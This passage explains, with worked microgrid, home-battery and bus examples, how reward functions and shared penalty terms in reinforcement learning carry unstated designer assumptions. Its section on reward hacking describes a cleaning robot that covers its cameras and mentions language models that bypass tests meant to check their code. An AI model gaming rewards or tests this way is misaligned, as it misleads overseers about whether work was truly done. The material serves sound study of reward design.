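# Hidden designer assumptions in reinforcement-learning reward functions and shared penalty terms

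## What a reward function states and what it leaves out

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trying actions and receiving a number, called the reward, after each one. The reward function is the rule that produces this number. Engineers have used the method to play board games, drive simulated cars and run the batteries of small power networks. The program learns which behaviour makes the total reward large without being shown the correct actions, and it settles on that behaviour whether or not its designers wanted it.

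Roy (2024), in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, points out that reward functions are attractive because a designer need not know how to solve a task, only how to score a solution. But the score then has to include everything the designer wants. Designers leave things out, sometimes because they forgot them and sometimes because they took them for granted. A few of the choices that matter, such as the length of a time step, hardly look like statements about goals. A hidden assumption is a belief about the task, or about good behaviour, that a reward function depends on but does not state.

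### States, actions and rewards

Atef, Alahakoon and colleagues (2026), in *Operational Value of Multi-Horizon Load Forecasts for Energy Management*, trained a controller for a simulated microgrid, a local power network serving 1,000 households in Rockhampton, Australia. The network has solar panels, wind turbines, a battery, a hydrogen store, a backup diesel generator and a link to the public grid. Every hour, the controller receives the state, which describes the charge in the battery, the hydrogen in the tank, the hour, the sun, the wind, the demand and the prices. It then chooses an action, which sets how fast to charge or discharge the battery, whether to make or use hydrogen, and how much diesel power to use in an outage. The simulation returns the resulting state and a reward. The policy is the learned rule for choosing an action in each state.

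What the learning process tries to make large is the return, the sum of all rewards with later ones counting for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 90% of its full value and a reward two steps away for 81%. Weather and demand vary by chance, so the aim is the highest average return.

Expressing a goal as a single running total of reward already assumes something about the designer's preferences. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) proves that a reward and a discount factor can reproduce a designer's preferences between possible histories, meaning sequences of events, if and only if five conditions hold. Four are the classical axioms of expected utility: the designer can compare any two prospects, has no circular preferences, keeps the same preference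 between two prospects when the same third possibility is mixed into both, and has a break-even point at which a gamble between a better and a worse outcome is as good as a certain middling one. The fifth is that putting the same event before two histories shrinks the gap in preference between them by exactly the discount factor. A power engineer may run into problems with the break-even condition. For example, a hospital manager who would accept no added chance of a blackout, however large the saving, has no break-even point, so no finite penalty can express her preference.

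### A main term and its penalties

Most hand-written rewards share a form:

r = m − (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ)

The main term m measures what the designer chiefly wants, such as profit, distance covered or money not spent. Each p measures something unwanted. The number w in front of it is its penalty weight, and the product of the two is a penalty term. The microgrid reward of Atef and colleagues fits the pattern:

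r = −(operating cost) − 5.00 × (unmet demand) − 0.02 × |battery level − target| − 0.01 × |hydrogen level − target|

Operating cost here is the money spent on electricity, minus the money earned by selling it, plus charges for using the battery, the diesel generator and the hydrogen equipment. Unmet demand is the energy, in kilowatt-hours, that households wanted but the system did not supply. The two storage levels are fractions of full capacity.

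Since the main term is in Australian dollars, the weight of 5.00 means that it is worth spending up to A$5 to avoid one kilowatt-hour of unmet demand, about sixteen times the average price of buying that kilowatt-hour from the grid (A$0.306). This is an implied exchange rate, the amount of one thing worth giving up under the reward for one unit of another. Atef and colleagues reused the weights from their own earlier controller.

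The two level penalties, by contrast, steer the learner towards keeping a reserve; no one is billed when the battery strays from its target. Adding reward to guide learning, rather than to measure the desired outcome, is called reward shaping. *A Reinforcement Learning Approach for Optimal Control in Microgrids* (2025) has a purer example. Its reward sums trading revenue and battery wear, then subtracts a weighted penalty whenever the learner issues a command that the battery's physical limits would block. The simulation cuts such commands back anyway, so the weight only sets how strongly the penalty affects learning and doesn't express anyone's view of how bad the outcome is.

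A reward can also favour outcomes it does not measure. Atef and colleagues report that grid imports caused 29,074 kg of carbon emissions a year with their controller, compared with 29,797 kg for the same network without a battery. The reward has no term for carbon. Emissions fell because imports cost money, so lower import emissions are an implicit objective of this reward at these prices. One penalty may also serve several purposes. Keeping a battery half full, for example, protects against an outage and may reduce wear on the battery. A penalty is shared if it serves several purposes in this way or if a designer reuses it in rewards built for different goals.

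### The objective, the reward and the policy

It is easy to confuse what the designer wants, the formula the designer wrote, and the behaviour that training produced. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) treats the designer's preferences as too complex to codify exactly, so the learner always works on a proxy, an approximation of them. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) attribute the problem to limited time and effort. Their designer could in principle write down her own preferences, but with almost no time to do it, she is unsure which formula represents them. On either view, there is a gap between objective and reward before learning begins.

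Training may also fail to find the behaviour that scores best, so bad behaviour does not by itself show that the reward function is wrong. The reward function is at fault if the bad behaviour earns a higher return than the behaviour the designer wanted. Otherwise, the problem is in the training.

Researchers disagree about whether one can judge a reward apart from the algorithm that learns from it. *RDA* (2026), on designing rewards to fit an instruction, includes the algorithm in its definition of the best reward. Given an instruction I, an environment E, a learning algorithm L and a score S for how well behaviour fits the instruction, the best reward R is the one that maximises S(L(E, R), I). A reward is therefore good if the policy this learner produces with it in this environment does what the instruction asks. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues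 (2021) evaluate the reward independently of the learner. They consider the reward part of the problem, and think no one should change a problem to make a candidate solution look better. The *RDA* definition is more practical for someone who needs a working controller soon. Knox and colleagues' approach is better for finding hidden assumptions, because a reward tuned until one algorithm behaves well may depend on weaknesses that a stronger learner will not share.

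### Where assumptions hide

Anything without a term in a reward function's formula leaves the total unchanged. Knox and colleagues, following earlier work by Amodei and others, describe such an omission as an implicit expression of indifference. A call centre that pays its staff by the number of calls answered, for example, will get short calls. The microgrid reward adds up unmet demand over all 1,000 households, so an evening when one street loses all its power scores the same as an evening when every house loses a little, if the total shortfall in kilowatt-hours is the same. Even a familiar term such as "independence" can refer to more than one quantity. *AutoGrid AI* (2025) reports a microgrid's independence both as the share of time it spent disconnected from the grid (71.43%) and through the share of demand that the grid supplied (30.61%).

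Units matter because weights multiply numbers that carry no units. Someone who picks a train by adding the fare to the delay might choose a different train if the delay were measured in hours instead of minutes. If a programmer recorded the microgrid's battery level as a percentage instead of a fraction but kept the weight at 0.02, the penalty for straying from the target would become a hundred times as large.

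The weights in a reward function also carry assumptions. Giving two terms equal weight still sets a trade-off between them, perhaps without the designer meaning to. *Explainable Data-driven Deep Reinforcement Learning Methods for Optimal Energy Management in Buildings* (2026) uses a reward with two cost terms, one for grid interaction and one for net demand, and keeps their weights identical "for simplicity". Changing even one weight can greatly change behaviour. *A unified decision making framework for supply and demand management* (2017) notes that with a penalty of zero on unmet demand, each microgrid in its model maximises profit and satisfies no customer demand, while a very high penalty obliges it to supply its customers at every instant.

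A discount factor determines how far ahead an agent looks. Roy's rule of thumb puts the horizon at about 1/(1 − γ) steps, or roughly 100 steps for γ = 0.99. Atef and colleagues use 0.995 with hourly steps, which gives 200 hours, a little over eight days. Their electrolyser, the machine that makes the hydrogen, would need about 351 hours at full output to fill an empty tank. A reward that arrives at the end of those two weeks counts for about 17% of its undiscounted value, and one six months away counts for less than a billionth. The return therefore gives practically no credit for carrying summer energy into winter, even if the designers hoped for it. Designers may not intend the discount factor as a statement of what they want. Knox and colleagues observe that nearly all the driving papers they reviewed discount future reward because it helps deep reinforcement learning, whereas in the theorem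 of Bowling and colleagues the discount factor is part of the preference itself.

The time step is easy to overlook. A controller that works with hourly averages will not detect a ten-minute surge. Changing the step also changes the meaning of other numbers. With quarter-hour steps, a discount factor of 0.995 would give a planning horizon of 50 hours instead of 200. In the microgrid reward, the cost and unmet-demand terms scale with the length of the step but the two level penalties do not, so quarter-hour steps would penalize a stray battery level four times as often.

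Training usually runs in episodes, and nothing that happens after an episode ends counts toward the reward. If the episode ends at midnight, charge left in the battery then adds nothing to the reward, so the learner has an incentive to sell it beforehand. A penalty for straying from a target charge level counteracts this incentive, which may be part of the appeal of such terms.

Finally, a reward function leaves out which situations the training covers, and a policy can seem good until it meets one that training did not include. In the year of data behind the Rockhampton controller, the average and highest prices for exported electricity are both A$0.0601, so the price never changed. The controller receives the export price as part of its state, but training could not have corrected a policy that responds badly to a price change.

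A reward that works in training can fail elsewhere because it only has to match the designer's objective in the situations and behaviour that training produced. If the system is moved to a new setting or optimised harder than the designer tested, the assumptions that made the reward match the objective may no longer hold, even though the reward stays high.

Published papers often leave out details that readers need to check a reward function. Only one of the ten autonomous-driving papers that Knox and colleagues examined most closely fully described the reward function, the discount factor, the conditions that end an episode and the time step length.

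### Assumption, error and reward hacking

A hidden assumption need not do any harm. The level penalty is based on hourly steps, and at that step length it deducts 0.01 reward units an hour, equivalent to one Australian cent, when the battery is half its capacity away from target. If the battery stayed there all year, the total would be about A$88, which is small compared with the A$2,440 annual savings under the controller that works without forecasts. With quarter-hour steps, the assumption would matter, because the same formula would deduct about A$350 a year, more than the A$326 that Atef and colleagues credit to their demand forecasts.

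An error is something in the written reward that its designer would correct on sight, such as a plus where a minus belongs. Reward hacking is behaviour in which the policy scores well in a way the designer would reject. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) retells a well-known example from 2016, in which a cleaning robot earns reward for not seeing any mess and so closes its cameras. Closing the cameras is the hack, and the hidden assumption in the reward is that a mess the cameras do not show is not there. A robot that cannot cover its cameras could run for years without exposing that assumption. If the programmer had flipped a sign, so that visible mess earned points, that would be an error, and the robot would not need a clever strategy to expose it. *The Missing Half* (2026), which describes reward hacking as the exploitation of unintended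 shortcuts, cites newer cases in which language models bypass the tests meant to check their code.

Knox and colleagues dislike the term because it implies the learner is at fault for correctly optimising a flawed formula. They have a point, but the term is useful for distinguishing cases where the score is high and the result is bad.

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of the problem. They call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the expected return under the true reward. This condition is extremely strict because expected return is a weighted sum of how often a policy takes each action in each state. If two rewards rank policies differently, some change in those frequencies will raise one return and lower the other. When all policies are allowed, including those that choose actions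 at random, the only exception is a constant reward, which ranks all policies equally. Leaving terms out to make a reward narrower and seemingly safer does not usually help.

If nearly every imperfect reward is hackable in this sense, calling a particular reward hackable conveys little about it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a more informative definition. A proxy must correlate with the true reward over the states and actions that some base policy visits, and hacking occurs when optimising the proxy breaks this correlation and leaves the true reward lower than under the base policy. Harm is therefore relative to a reference point, which needs to be chosen carefully. Marklund and colleagues argue against using the best achievable result, since a policy can fall well short of it and still do good. They compare with what would have happened if no one had deployed the system. An outcome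 worse than that is detrimental but not necessarily catastrophic, as when a robot knocks over a vase.

### A house with a battery

We can work out a reward's assumptions by hand using a much smaller system than the Rockhampton one. The example here is a single house with solar panels, a 10 kilowatt-hour battery and a grid connection. Each time step is one hour. The state is the hour, the battery's charge, the solar output and the household's demand, and the action is how much energy to put into or take out of the battery. The house then buys any shortfall at A$0.31 per kilowatt-hour and sells any surplus at A$0.06, close to the averages in Atef and colleagues' data. Charging and discharging each lose 5%, as in their battery, so a kilowatt-hour put in gives back about 0.90. One owner wants the lowest operating cost. Another wants autonomy, which in energy engineering means how far the house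 meets its demand without the outside grid. If the grid connection fails while the battery is empty and the sun is down, demand goes unmet, and both owners are likely to write the same penalty for that.

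## Operating cost and autonomy: what each reward assumes

At a flat price of A$0.31 per kilowatt-hour, there is no reason to buy electricity at night and store it for later. Suppose instead, for illustration, that the supplier charges 0.10 per kilowatt-hour at night and 0.40 in the evening, in any currency, and that the battery loses 10% of the energy when charging and another 10% when discharging. Each owner trains a controller on a reward with one term. The owner who wants low operating cost uses minus the money spent on electricity, and the owner who wants autonomy uses minus the kilowatt-hours imported. Assume that training works and each controller learns the policy with the highest return.

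### Buying at night

After a cloudy day, the battery is empty at midnight. A controller could fill it by buying 10 kWh at 0.10 per kWh, for 1.00. The battery would store 9 kWh and deliver 8.1 kWh in the evening, replacing imports that would have cost 0.40 per kWh, or 3.24 in total. The purchase would save 2.24 but increase the house's imports by 1.9 kWh, because 10 kWh bought at night would replace only 8.1 kWh bought in the evening.

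The purchase raises the cost reward by 2.24 and lowers the autonomy reward by 1.9, so only the cost controller makes it. The autonomy controller would not buy even if night electricity were free, because its reward does not include prices. The cost reward, in turn, gives no weight to autonomy. Buying at night saves money whenever the evening price is more than about 1.23 times the night price (1 divided by 0.81), so with an evening price of 0.13 the cost controller would still import the extra 1.9 kWh to save 0.05.

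An owner who cares about both cost and autonomy could use a reward that subtracts the cost plus a penalty of w for each kilowatt-hour imported. Here w is the amount the owner would pay to avoid importing one kilowatt-hour. The night purchase then changes the reward by 2.24 − 1.9w, which is positive if w is below about 1.18. The cost reward sets w to zero and the autonomy reward in effect makes it infinite, and I doubt many homeowners would choose either value.

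### The same penalty in both rewards

Both owners now worry about lost supply, and each adds the same penalty of 0.5 for every kilowatt-hour of unmet demand. On an evening when the battery is empty and the household wants 10 kWh, a controller that can switch off appliances has two simple options:

| Reward | Import all 10 kWh | Cut all 10 kWh |
|---|---|---|
| Minus cost, minus 0.5 per kWh unmet | −4.00 | −5.00 |
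| Minus imports, minus 0.5 per kWh unmet | −10.00 | −5.00 |

The cost controller serves every load because the penalty for an unmet kilowatt-hour, 0.5, is higher than any price it has to pay. The autonomy controller receives the same penalty for an unmet kilowatt-hour but a penalty of 1 for an imported one, so it cuts any load that the solar panels and battery can't supply.

The penalty term is written the same way in both rewards, but its 0.5 is an amount of money in the cost reward and half a kilowatt-hour of imports in the autonomy reward. Under the autonomy reward, going without two kilowatt-hours is therefore exactly as bad as importing one. An owner who wants autonomy needs a penalty above 1 to keep the house supplied.

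The cost controller also depends on the assumption that the price stays below 0.5. The highest purchase price in the Rockhampton data is A$0.4571, so a penalty of 0.5 would exceed it by about four cents. If the price rose to 0.60 for an hour, the controller would switch everything off for that hour.

The shape of the penalty matters as well as its size. *Stochastic Optimal Control Problems for the Cost-Optimal Management of a Standalone Microgrid* (Takam and Fruiba, 2025) models a building with solar panels, a battery and a generator whose fuel tank the manager can fill only once. Its "discomfort cost" for unmet demand grows with the square of the shortfall, to emphasise the severity of large shortfalls. Squaring also makes the penalty for small shortfalls close to zero. If the house's cost reward charged 0.5x² for x kilowatt-hours unmet in an hour, the best policy at an evening price of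 0.40 would leave 0.4 kWh unmet every hour. That may be fine for a heater that can run a little cooler, but not for a machine that stops when its supply falls short.

### Autonomy as a share of demand

A designer may prefer to define autonomy as a percentage. Suppose the household wants 20 kWh in a day, gets 12 kWh from its own panels and battery, and imports the other 8. Three reasonable formulas all give 60%, until the controller cuts the 8 kWh:

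| Measure of autonomy | Before the cut | After the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Local supply ÷ demand served | 60% | 100% |
| 1 − (imports ÷ demand wanted) | 60% | 100% |
| Local supply ÷ demand wanted | 60% | 60% |

Only the last measure gives no reward for leaving people without power. Whether adding the 0.5 penalty to the first measure helps depends on how the programmer records the share. Cutting the first kilowatt-hour raises the share from 60% to about 63.2%. Recorded as a fraction, that is a gain of 0.032, which the penalty easily outweighs. In percentage points the gain is 3.2, so the controller makes the cut despite the penalty.

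Something similar happens in Atef, Alahakoon and colleagues' *Feasibility-Aware Energy Management of a Hydrogen-Enabled Community Microgrid* (2026), which describes the controller whose weights their forecasting study reused. They report the renewable share of the electricity entering the system as a performance measure, not as part of the reward. When they raised the chance of a grid outage from 1% to 5% an hour, unmet demand rose from 9,254 to 49,585 kWh a year, but the renewable share stayed at 91.2%. Their annual totals give a slight increase, from 91.16% to 91.18%, because the outages prevented more imports than the diesel generator replaced. Atef and colleagues warn that the measure is too insensitive to describe how well the system copes with outages.

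### Exports, wear, emissions and lost supply

The one-term rewards for the house leave out exports. If the cost owner adds income from selling surplus solar power at 0.06, the controller still stores the surplus, since a kilowatt-hour stored at noon saves 0.324 in the evening. At an export price above 0.324, it would sell at noon and buy back after dark. The autonomy owner might count exports by replacing imports with net imports. Exporting a kilowatt-hour at noon and importing 0.81 kWh in the evening would then score 0.19 better than storing it, so the best policy would never use the battery. Imports and net imports can differ widely. In the outage study's baseline, the Rockhampton community exported about 10 GWh more than it imported, yet its imports equaled about a third of its demand.

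Battery wear is missing too. The night purchase moves 18.1 kWh into and out of the battery, and it would stop being profitable if each kilowatt-hour moved caused about 0.12 of wear. But some rewards do include wear. *A Review of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Smart Building Energy Management* (2020) describes one that includes it alongside trading profit, retail profit and a demand penalty. Atef and colleagues charge A$0.01 per kilowatt-hour moved. DeeR's *Two storage devices environment*, the documentation for a simulated off-grid house, prices a battery at €500 per kilowatt-hour of capacity. Ignoring the difference in currency, a charge of 0.01 would take 25,000 full cycles to cover the price of that battery, or 68 years at one cycle a day. At a fifth of the price, it would still take almost 14 years. A charge this low assumes that batteries are cheap or that using them hardly ages them.

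Whether the night purchase raises carbon emissions depends on which power stations run at night. It lowers them if generating electricity in the evening emits more than 1.23 times as much carbon per kilowatt-hour as at night, and raises them if the ratio is lower. The forecasting study uses the same emissions factor for every hour, so, as Atef and colleagues acknowledge, it cannot measure any emissions saved by better timing.

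The autonomy reward is a proxy for low emissions only if local energy is cleaner than the grid. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Energy Storage Systems* (2021) describes a building in Avignon, France, where energy from the lead battery is not. The paper puts grid electricity at 53 g of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour. Manufacturing and replacing the battery adds 86 g per kilowatt-hour discharged, not counting emissions from the energy used to charge it. Discharging the battery to avoid importing grid electricity therefore increases emissions.

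A penalty on total unmet demand is the same regardless of which households go without. In the Rockhampton simulation, no change to the reward could protect the worst-off households, because the demand data are one representative household's demand multiplied by 1,000, and the model has no separate households.

### Exchange rates in the Rockhampton reward

The full Rockhampton reward includes enough prices to rank every source of electricity. The table gives the reward lost for each kilowatt-hour delivered, calculated from Atef and colleagues' published coefficients and efficiencies. The calculation assumes that the battery and the hydrogen store are filled with surplus solar power that the community could have exported.

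| Source | Reward lost per kWh delivered (A$) |
|---|---|
| Battery | 0.09 |
| Diesel generator | 0.20 |
| Hydrogen | 0.27 |
| Grid, average price | 0.31 |
| Grid, highest price | 0.46 |
| None: demand goes unmet | 5.00 |

Diesel power costs less than the average grid price. A controller free to choose would run the generator on ordinary days whenever grid electricity cost more than A$0.20, even though diesel emits 0.80 kg of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour by the paper's figures, compared with 0.45 kg for the grid. The simulation prevents this by allowing diesel only during outages. The assumption that diesel is for emergencies is not in the reward, so someone who copied the formula without that rule would get a very different controller.

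The hydrogen figure depends heavily on the export price. Making a kilogram of hydrogen takes about 51 kWh, and the fuel cell turns it back into about 20 kWh. At an export price of A$0.0601 per kWh, using that electricity forgoes A$3.08 of income, and the reward also charges A$2.40 for producing and using the hydrogen. Together these come to A$0.27 per kWh delivered. If the export price rose above about A$0.073, hydrogen would cost more than electricity at the average grid price. A reward that seems to encourage long-term storage would then mostly discourage it, without any change to its weights.

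With a penalty of A$5 per unmet kilowatt-hour, the controller has no reason to cut load to save money. The penalty still strongly affects how one judges the results. When outages became more frequent, the annual cash balance fell by 13%, from A$195,691 to A$169,892. Subtracting A$5 for every unmet kilowatt-hour gives a gain of about A$149,000 in the first case and a loss of about A$78,000 in the second. The operator's cash balance stays positive in both cases because export income continues while some households have no power.

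These sums do not match the training totals in the same study, the best of which was −8,938. Atef and colleagues could not identify which saved version of the policy produced the annual figures, so the published information does not explain the gap.

### The penalty for battery level

The battery-level penalty has a weight of 0.02 and a target of half full. Atef and colleagues list its purpose as "discourage boundary operation", meaning the battery should stay away from completely full or empty.

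How strongly the term does this depends on the size of the battery. Let the capacity be E kilowatt-hours. Adding x kilowatt-hours to a half-full battery moves its level by x/E, and keeping them there for n hours costs

0.02 × (x/E) × n.

Dividing by x gives the price gain needed on each kilowatt-hour, ignoring losses:

0.02n/E.

The amount added cancels out, so the same figure applies to a battery charged all the way to full.

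| Battery capacity | Gain per kWh needed to hold charge for 12 hours | Holding time that cancels a gain of 0.30 per kWh |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kWh | 0.24 | 15 hours |
| 10 kWh | 0.024 | 150 hours, about 6 days |
| 5,300 kWh (Rockhampton) | 0.000045 | 79,500 hours, about 9 years |

The penalty would prevent some useful overnight storage in a small battery, but it is far too weak to stop any worthwhile trade in the Rockhampton battery. The weight would have to be 10.6 instead of 0.02 to have the same effect there as in the house with the 10 kWh battery. A designer could avoid the problem by measuring the departure in kilowatt-hours rather than as a fraction of capacity.

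The penalty for unmet demand already encourages the controller to keep a reserve for outages, much more strongly than the level penalty does. If the grid fails at average demand, with no sun or wind, the generator and fuel cell can supply 330 of the 469 kW needed. Without charge in the battery, the remaining 139 kW goes unmet and costs about A$694 in an hour. At a 1% chance of an outage each hour, that charge is worth about A$7 an hour, compared with at most one cent from the level penalty. However, a one-hour outage requires less than 3% of the battery's capacity, and most outages are short because the simulation draws each hour's outage independently. Neither term gives the controller much reason to prepare for a two-day blackout.

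Atef and colleagues did not run an ablation study, in which researchers remove or change one part at a time to see what difference it makes. They accept that their experiment therefore cannot show that their hand-picked coefficients are the best ones, or that the level penalties help the equipment over its lifetime. The calculation above suggests that the battery term has little influence on decisions with money at stake, but it could still affect training.

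The outage study gives the battery weight in Australian dollars. In the companion study on forecasts, Atef and colleagues make the meaning of the numbers clearer. They give the same weight in "reward units", describe the level terms as shaping penalties rather than cash costs, and report training results in reward units too. This stops readers from mistaking a higher training score for money saved. Both studies still give the weight on unmet demand in dollars, but it reflects a judgement about how much a blackout matters. No one pays it, and neither study includes it in operating cost.

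Both studies describe the same 1,000 households and the same annual data, but the outage study reports 1,387 MWh of imports and the forecasting study about 58 MWh, so their results should not be combined.

Takam and Fruiba instead account for stored energy once, at the end of the planning period, with a charge if the battery is below a reference level and a credit if it is above. The amount depends on the kilowatt-hours missing or left over, after conversion losses, so a larger battery does not reduce it. Someone must still choose the reference level and the prices, but an owner can compare those prices with an electricity bill.

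### Off-grid systems

An off-grid home has no grid imports to reduce, so autonomy means avoiding unmet demand. An early example is the Belgian house that François-Lavet, Taralla and colleagues simulated in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Solutions for Energy Microgrids Management* (2016). The house used about 18 kWh a day and had solar panels, a 15 kWh battery and a hydrogen store. The reward added €0.10 for each kilowatt-hour of hydrogen produced, subtracted the same amount for each one used, and subtracted €2 for each kilowatt-hour of unmet demand. The controller decided only whether to fill the hydrogen store, drain it or leave it idle. The battery automatically covered whatever demand it could.

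The €2 penalty covers both of the homeowners' objectives, since a failure of autonomy is also the main operating cost in this house. It is lower than the A$5 used in Rockhampton but still twenty times the value placed on a kilowatt-hour of hydrogen. *On overfitting and asymptotic bias in batch reinforcement learning with partial observability* (2017) reused the house and the €2 penalty to study a different question, how well a controller learns from limited data.

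Less obviously, the hydrogen income assumes that every kilowatt-hour of hydrogen will eventually be worth €0.10 to someone. The reward credits hydrogen as soon as the house makes it, and the model sets no upper limit on the tank, so summer production always earns money whether or not anyone needs the hydrogen in winter. This immediate credit does get around the short planning horizon of a discounted return, because the controller is rewarded in July for energy it may use in January.

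This reward has no term for battery wear. François-Lavet and colleagues account for equipment purchases separately, in a lifetime cost of energy, and DeeR's documentation lists a battery life of 20 years regardless of how heavily the controller uses it. The assumption that use causes no wear is therefore in the equipment data, and a reader who checks only the reward would miss it.

The Avignon building shows what can happen without any penalty for unmet demand. It contains a data centre that must run on solar power alone, and a simulation ends early if the stored energy runs out. The designers wanted to minimise carbon emissions, so their natural first choice was a reward of minus the emissions in each hour. Because every hour then lowers the total, the best policy is to let the data centre fail as soon as possible. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Energy Storage Systems* fixes this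 by adding 1 for every hour of operation and scaling emissions so that no hour can score below zero. That constant is the only part of the reward that protects the data centre's supply. It makes one more hour of running worth as much as avoiding the highest emissions possible in an hour. The project also required the building to get 35% of its electricity from its own panels, but the reward has no term for this. The designers checked the target after training and found that the learned policy missed it by 0.1%.

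## How one penalty can stand in for several objectives

A penalty for unmet demand works reasonably well for the off-grid Belgian house, but adding the same kind of penalty to the autonomy reward left the grid-connected house without power. Whether one penalty can replace several objectives depends on a condition that is hard to maintain.

### The condition for an exact stand-in

The designer of an electric shuttle bus might want to save electricity and keep passengers comfortable. She could cover both objectives with one penalty on motor effort, which the bus already records, because hard acceleration uses energy and throws passengers about.

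Let P(π) be the total effort expected under a policy π. Let G₁(π), …, Gₖ(π) be the expected totals of the things she wants to avoid (here, energy used and discomfort), and let v₁, …, vₖ be what one unit of each costs her. With penalty weight λ, the effort penalty is an exact stand-in if

λP(π) = v₁G₁(π) + … + vₖGₖ(π) + c

for every policy available to the bus, with the same constant c each time. The constant is harmless because it shifts every policy's score by the same amount.

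Suppose each unit of effort uses 1 kWh and causes half a unit of discomfort, and the designer assigns a penalty of 1 to each kilowatt-hour and 2 to each unit of discomfort. Each unit of effort then adds 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2 to the total penalty, so a single effort penalty with λ = 2 exactly matches the two separate penalties. Either method gives a penalty of 4 for a gentle run with 2 units of effort and 10 for a brisk run with 5 units.

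A weaker condition is that the penalty and the true costs rank the policies in the same order. This is of limited use because the penalty is rarely the whole reward. Suppose two policies have true costs of 1 and 2 and penalties of 1 and 10, so the rankings agree. If the main reward term is worth 5 under the first policy and 8 under the second, the true totals are 4 and 6, but the written reward gives 4 and −2. The learner therefore picks the first policy, although the second is better. The written and true total rewards, including the main term, must rank the policies in the same order.

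The weaker condition is even more restrictive if policies can act at random. Suppose three policies have true costs of 1, 2 and 3 and penalties of 1, 2 and 10. A policy that follows the first 60% of the time and the third 40% of the time has a lower expected true cost than the second policy (1.8 against 2) but a higher expected penalty (4.6 against 2). By the classical utility theorem that Bowling and colleagues build on, two quantities that rank all such mixtures the same way can differ only by a positive multiplier and a constant. The designer can absorb the multiplier into λ, so the weaker condition reduces to the exact one.

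### How a change of setting breaks the match

At night the bus returns from the hospital empty. Each unit of effort still uses 1 kWh but no longer jolts any passengers, so the correct penalty per unit falls from 2 to 1, while the reward function still deducts 2. Suppose a brisk run takes 3 more units of effort than a gentle one, and arriving sooner is worth 5. With passengers aboard, the correct penalty for the extra effort is 6, so the bus should drive gently. When the bus is empty, the correct penalty is 3, so it should drive briskly, but the reward function still deducts 6 and the bus drives gently. Setting λ to 1 would fix the night runs but make the bus drive too hard by day.

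No other value of λ works for both day and night. To be exact, λ must equal the cost of a kilowatt-hour plus half the weight given to a unit of discomfort by day, but only the cost of a kilowatt-hour at night. These values are equal only if discomfort has zero weight, which would mean the designer had only one objective.

New options can also reverse the ranking. Suppose the city opens a road over a hill. The old road, with its many stops, takes 4 units of effort and causes 2 units of discomfort, for a true cost of 8. The hill road takes 5 units of effort because of the climb, but the ride is smooth and the true cost is 5. The bus keeps to the old road under every positive λ, since λ multiplies both effort figures equally.

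The designer may also decide later that comfort matters twice as much as before. A unit of effort on the old road should then carry a penalty of 3 instead of 2. Raising λ to 3 is correct there, but it makes the penalty on the hill three times what it should be. With separate terms for energy and comfort, she could change only the comfort weight. The battery-level penalty at Rockhampton combines reserve and wear in the same way, so an operator could not give more weight to one without giving more weight to the other.

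A shared penalty can still be reasonable. If the bus always ran full and only on the old road, measuring discomfort separately would add a sensor and change nothing. But the assumption that effort covers both objectives then applies only to that road and those passengers, and the formula λP does not include that restriction.

### Compromises that no weights select

Separate terms solve the shuttle's problem, but adding them together has its own limit. Suppose the designer scores three driving styles out of 10 for punctuality and for comfort, and the reward is a weighted sum of the two scores.

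| Driving style | Punctuality | Comfort | Weights 0.8 and 0.2 | Weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Weights 0.2 and 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 0 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Balanced | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Gentle | 0 | 10 | 2 | 5 | 8 |

The balanced style is a sensible choice for a hospital bus, and neither of the others beats it on both scores, but it is never optimal. If punctuality has weight w and comfort has weight 1 − w, the balanced style always scores 4, and the better of the other two scores at least 5. A designer who slowly raises the weight on comfort will see the bus switch directly from fast to gentle at w = 0.5. She may conclude that the learner is unstable or that she hasn't found the right weight yet, but no weight will produce the balanced style.

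Mixing policies complicates this a little. If the bus drives fast on half of its runs and gently on the other half, its average scores are 5 and 5, which beats the balanced style on both counts. A designer who cares only about long-run averages should therefore prefer the mixture, though a patient who is late for half of their appointments and shaken on the way to the other half probably won't care about the averages. Even if the designer prefers the mixture, the weights do not select it, because at w = 0.5 both styles and every mixture of them score exactly 5.

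A single number can express the designer's preference. She could score each day by the lower of its two totals, which gives 4 to a balanced day and 0 to either extreme. It is harder to divide that score into rewards for each step. Bowling and colleagues note that a step's reward can always be defined as the change in utility it causes, but that change may depend on everything that happened before. A smooth kilometre, for example, adds value only if the day has been punctual so far, so the bus's state would have to include the running totals. A weighted sum avoids this by assuming that every smooth kilometre is worth the same.

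The alternative is to keep the objectives separate instead of adding them together. In *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Mannion, Devlin and colleagues describe a setting in which the reward is a vector with one component for each objective. Roy trained a multi-objective system for designing drug molecules that can aim at different goals to explore the whole range of trade-offs. Someone must still choose among the results, but can do so after seeing the trade-offs.

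### Objectives missing from the reward

So far the designer has known which objectives her penalty covers, but often the reward function omits something that matters and no other term stands in for it. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) treats this as normal and compares it with employment and business contracts, which are routinely incomplete because writing a complete one is costly or impossible. Likewise, some rewards cannot be implemented with known techniques. The paper advises designing on the assumption that the reward function will stay incomplete, instead of treating each omission as a mistake.

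Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, analyze how much harm an omission from an objective can do in a simplified world. A person cares about L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so a constraint C(s) ≤ 0 rules out some states s, and C increases with every attribute. The person gives a robot a proxy objective that counts only J of the L attributes, where J < L. The robot then increases the proxy towards its highest attainable value.

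If this process settles, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the robot could lower a missing attribute slightly, use the freed resources to raise one the proxy includes, and score higher, so the process would not have settled.

Ending at the minimum need not be terrible, if the minimum is tolerable. The main theorem gives the conditions under which it is as bad as one likes:

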